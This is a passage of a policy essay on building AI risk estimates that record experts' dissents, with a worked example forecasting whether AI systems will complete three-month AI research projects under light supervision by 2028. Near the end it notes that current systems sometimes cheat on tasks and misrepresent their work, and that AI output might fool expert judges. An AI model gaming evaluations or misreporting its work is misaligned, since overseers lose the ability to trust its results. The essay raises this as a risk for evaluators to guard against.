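The International AI Safety Report looks like the best place to start. Its organizers could confirm that the footnote rule applies, extend it to the writers and senior advisers, and require dissenters to give reasons. Bommasani would prefer that the report only summarize evidence, because more than 100 people already spend many months on it. But recording contributors' existing disagreements takes much less work than resolving them.

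The international AI summits would be a poor choice because their purpose changes with politics. At the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to the full range of AI risks. Her successor, J.D. Vance, told the 2025 summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety."

### Protecting dissenters

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator of civilian nuclear power. An employee there can submit a "differing professional opinion" about, for example, a possible safety failure at a power plant. Three people review it, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the decision, and a surrogate can present the case to keep the employee anonymous.

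Many other dissent channels only notify managers of a disagreement, and the managers have little obligation to respond. The commission's procedure is meant to settle the issue, and Hastings-Woodhouse considers that approach better suited to technical disputes. For an AI report, the panel should decide only whether the dissent meets the standard for publication, because a panel that also had to resolve the disagreement might bring back forced consensus.

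Legal protection is less certain. Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, and the US office that handles whistleblower complaints says it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use them. Government contractors are protected when they report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore supports a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

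That change would help people inside a government project but do little for a professor who loses a company's research funding after criticizing its model. A surrogate might not help much either, since so few people may know the facts in a dissent that the dissenter could be identified. A host could ask companies to promise in writing not to penalize reviewers, and publish the names of those that refuse.

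The person responsible for the main judgment also needs protection, as the 2025 removal of the National Intelligence Council's acting chair suggests. A government that commissions an AI risk report should therefore appoint the chair for a fixed term and give up the power to dismiss the chair over the report's conclusions.

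## What would an AI risk estimate with dissents look like?

An estimate could address whether, by the end of 2028, AI systems will be able to complete research projects that take a skilled person months, with little human supervision. The question matters most for research on AI itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating this research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Governments would then have less time to prepare for new dangers, and people who no longer did the research could lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

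### What would count as yes?

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), there is no commonly agreed yardstick for how far AI has automated AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains that forecasters have had to rely on proxies, such as computing power or the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Whoever writes the estimate therefore has to define the terms first, perhaps like this:

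| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| AI system | One model or a team of them, including models that a company has not released |
| Research project | A project in AI research that would take an experienced researcher three months, or about 520 working hours |
| Light supervision | A person sets the question and the budget, then spends at most two hours a week on the project |
| Able to complete | On at least 10 of 20 unpublished projects, experts who don't know who did the work rate the AI system's result at least as highly as a researcher's |

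The limit on supervision comes to 26 hours over 13 weeks, or 5 percent of the time the researcher would have needed. The projects have to be unpublished so that the system can't have learned the results in training.

Other definitions would produce other answers. If the projects included biology, a yes would be less likely, because laboratory experiments take time however fast the AI works. The table also sets no limit on cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter term, "R&D automatability", which requires AI systems to match human researchers at equal cost. A forecaster using that definition would reasonably give a lower probability, and would seem to disagree with one who had ignored cost.

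### The closest published answers

Chan and colleagues come closest to answering the question. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI systems will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, but give no probability.

The extrapolation relies on METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If systems could manage 16-hour tasks in September 2026, a starting point chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, they would need five doublings to reach 512 hours, or roughly three months of work.

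| Time per doubling | Date when systems reach three-month projects |
|---|---|
| 3 months | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2028 |
| 5 months | October 2028 |
| 6 months | March 2029 |
| 7 months | August 2029 |

At the recent pace, systems would meet the deadline a year early. At the older pace, they would miss it by eight months.

The calculation also assumes that success on tidy test tasks carries over to messy real projects. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) describes results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. The success rate rose rapidly, from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1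 percent in July 2026, but the systems still failed at about five projects in six.

AI companies have more direct evidence, because they can observe AI systems doing real AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. But a company could reach 26 percent by delegating many short tasks, so the figure doesn't show that the systems can handle long ones.

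OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A 520-hour project contains 65 eight-hour tasks, so at that rate people would have to intervene at least 33 times. Thirty-three interventions would fit within the 26-hour limit if they averaged about 47 minutes or less, even though that many sounds like more than light supervision. OpenAI did not publish how long its interventions took, but an official could ask the company.

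Some published claims are about a harder achievement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. But a company can set a target it has only a modest chance of meeting. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Such a system could presumably also complete a three-month project with a little help, so Clark should consider that capability at least as likely.

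Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is much vaguer. The company writes that AI systems able to develop their own successors are not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". An official can't tell from this whether to plan for such systems to arrive in 2027 or 2035.

### Skeptics who answer a different question

Some of the best-developed skeptical arguments are about whether AI progress will start to speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. More capable AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of the strengths of these three effects exceeds 1.

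They estimate the effect of research on algorithms at about 1 and the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The effect of capability on research would therefore have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. That means each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

Anthropic's engineers reported that its AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points. Each point therefore added roughly 9 percent, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though they think the effect is getting stronger.

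The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September 2026, he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that he could be wrong. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger, but that assumes a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity, which they consider very likely an overestimate. If AI had made researchers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the feedback would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

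Neither calculation shows whether AI systems will be able to complete three-month projects. They could do so even if a shortage of computing power for experiments kept overall progress steady. So Naam could accept a 60 percent chance of a yes without contradicting himself.

Some of the supporting arguments bear on the question. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests why longer work may be harder. AI agents do well where they can test many ideas cheaply, and worse where each test is slow and expensive, as in pre-training, the initial stage of building a model.

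However, in a report on Anthropic's research quoted by Noahpinion, METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration in progress. If so, future systems may improve faster than the past trend implies.

### Choosing the judgment and the dissenters

None of these sources supplies a main judgment that the owner of an estimate could adopt unchanged. The example below uses 60 percent because systems would meet the deadline even if their progress slowed somewhat, but their poor record on messy projects makes a higher figure hard to defend. Another owner could reasonably choose 40 percent. An expert who thought the chance was 30 percent might dissent from an estimate of 60 percent but not from one of 40 percent, so the choice of main judgment partly determines who dissents.

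Deciding who deserved a dissent was also difficult. Naam is a prominent skeptic, but his estimate concerns self-sustaining progress. Treating each publication as a separate opinion would be misleading, because it would count Clark and Cunningham three times each. Clark signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, wrote the newsletter with the 60 percent forecast, and co-wrote Anthropic's article on AI systems that build their successors. Cunningham led the economics paper and co-wrote the article on apple-picking and a research note in which METR (2026) "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration.

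The example estimate therefore has ten fictional reviewers, whose reasons come from the published arguments. Its likelihoods are illustrative, and none of the people or organizations named here has agreed to the text.

> AI systems will likely (60 percent) be able to complete three-month AI research projects under light supervision by December 31, 2028. The length of the tasks they can complete has recently doubled about every three months, and they would meet the deadline even if that pace slowed somewhat. Seven of our ten reviewers broadly agree. Our confidence in this judgment is low because the trend comes mostly from short, tidy tasks and companies publish little about longer projects. Two reviewers who study AI agents at work think AI systems are unlikely (25 percent) to meet the deadline. At one leading company, people intervene in most successful tasks of four to eight hours, and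 these reviewers expect longer projects to need much more help, especially when each experiment takes weeks. One reviewer who builds AI systems thinks they are very likely (85 percent) to meet it. She believes AI is already speeding up AI research, so the past trend understates future progress. No reviewer expects AI systems to produce work that convinces expert judges but fails when others repeat the experiments. If that happened, our test would overstate what the systems can do, and governments would need to have some results repeated before relying on the test. We would raise our estimate if AI systems completed one-month projects in independent trials by the end of 2027. We would lower it if people were still intervening in most day-long tasks by then, or if task length were taking more than six months to double.

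Nobody in the specimen argues that AI systems might fool the judges, but the possibility is worth including because, as Chan and colleagues note, current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. The definition of success could have required someone to repeat every result, but repeating 20 three-month projects would take one researcher five years, so checking a few is more practical.

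### Cutting it to three sentences

A minister may read only a short version:

> AI systems will likely (60 percent) be able to complete three-month AI research projects under light supervision by the end of 2028. Two of ten reviewers, who study AI agents at work, put the chance at 25 percent because people still intervene in most day-long tasks. Another reviewer, who builds AI systems, puts it at 85 percent because AI is already speeding up AI research. Our confidence is low because the evidence comes mostly from short, well-defined tasks.

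Both dissents survive, each with a probability, a reason and some indication of the dissenters' expertise, because each reason is short enough to fit in a clause. The Energy Department's dissent in the 2002 key judgments on Iraq was about as short, but gave no reason.

The possibility that the judges will be fooled no longer appears. Dissenters can insist on seeing the sentence that describes their view, but an alternative that nobody believes has no one to defend it when an editor cuts for space. The owner would have to keep it in, perhaps by cutting the sentence on confidence instead.

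The indicators are also gone, though a careful reader could infer one from the skeptics' reason. If people start to intervene less often, the case for 25 percent gets weaker.

A one-sentence summary of the estimate leaves out the reasons for the dissents. For example, "AI systems have a 60 percent chance of completing three-month research projects by the end of 2028, though reviewers' estimates range from 25 to 85 percent" gives only the spread of views. It also makes the reviewers look more divided than they are, since seven of the ten broadly agree.

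### Compared with a median and "experts disagree"

If the seven reviewers in the majority all chose 60 percent, the median of the ten estimates would also be 60 percent. It would stay there even if the two skeptics lowered their estimates from 25 percent to 5 percent.

Suppose a minister is deciding whether to spend $50 million on a team to inspect research at AI companies. The team would save $100 million if AI systems could complete three-month projects by the end of 2028, and nothing otherwise. These figures are invented.

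With only the median, the minister can quickly calculate an expected saving of $60 million and approve the team, and someone can later check the forecast against what happened. The specimen also gives three dissenters more space than the seven people who agree, which a median avoids.

If the minister reads only that "experts disagree", she can't do the calculation. She could commission another study, but she wouldn't know what it should examine. She could also cite the sentence to support whatever she already wanted to do. The sentence's one advantage is that nobody will mistake it for a precise forecast.

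With the specimen, the minister can see that her decision depends on whether the skeptics are right. At their 25 percent, the expected saving is only $25 million, so the team isn't worth its cost. The optimist's 85 percent wouldn't change the decision, because the team is already worthwhile at 60 percent. The minister can therefore concentrate on the skeptics' reason and ask AI companies how often people intervene in longer projects and how long each intervention takes. If most take five minutes, the skeptics' case is much weaker, but if they take half a day, she might wait before paying for the full team.

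Real medians also omit the reasoning behind them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study that asked whether growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. An official could use either number in a calculation like the minister's, but would need the forecasters' reasons to choose between them.
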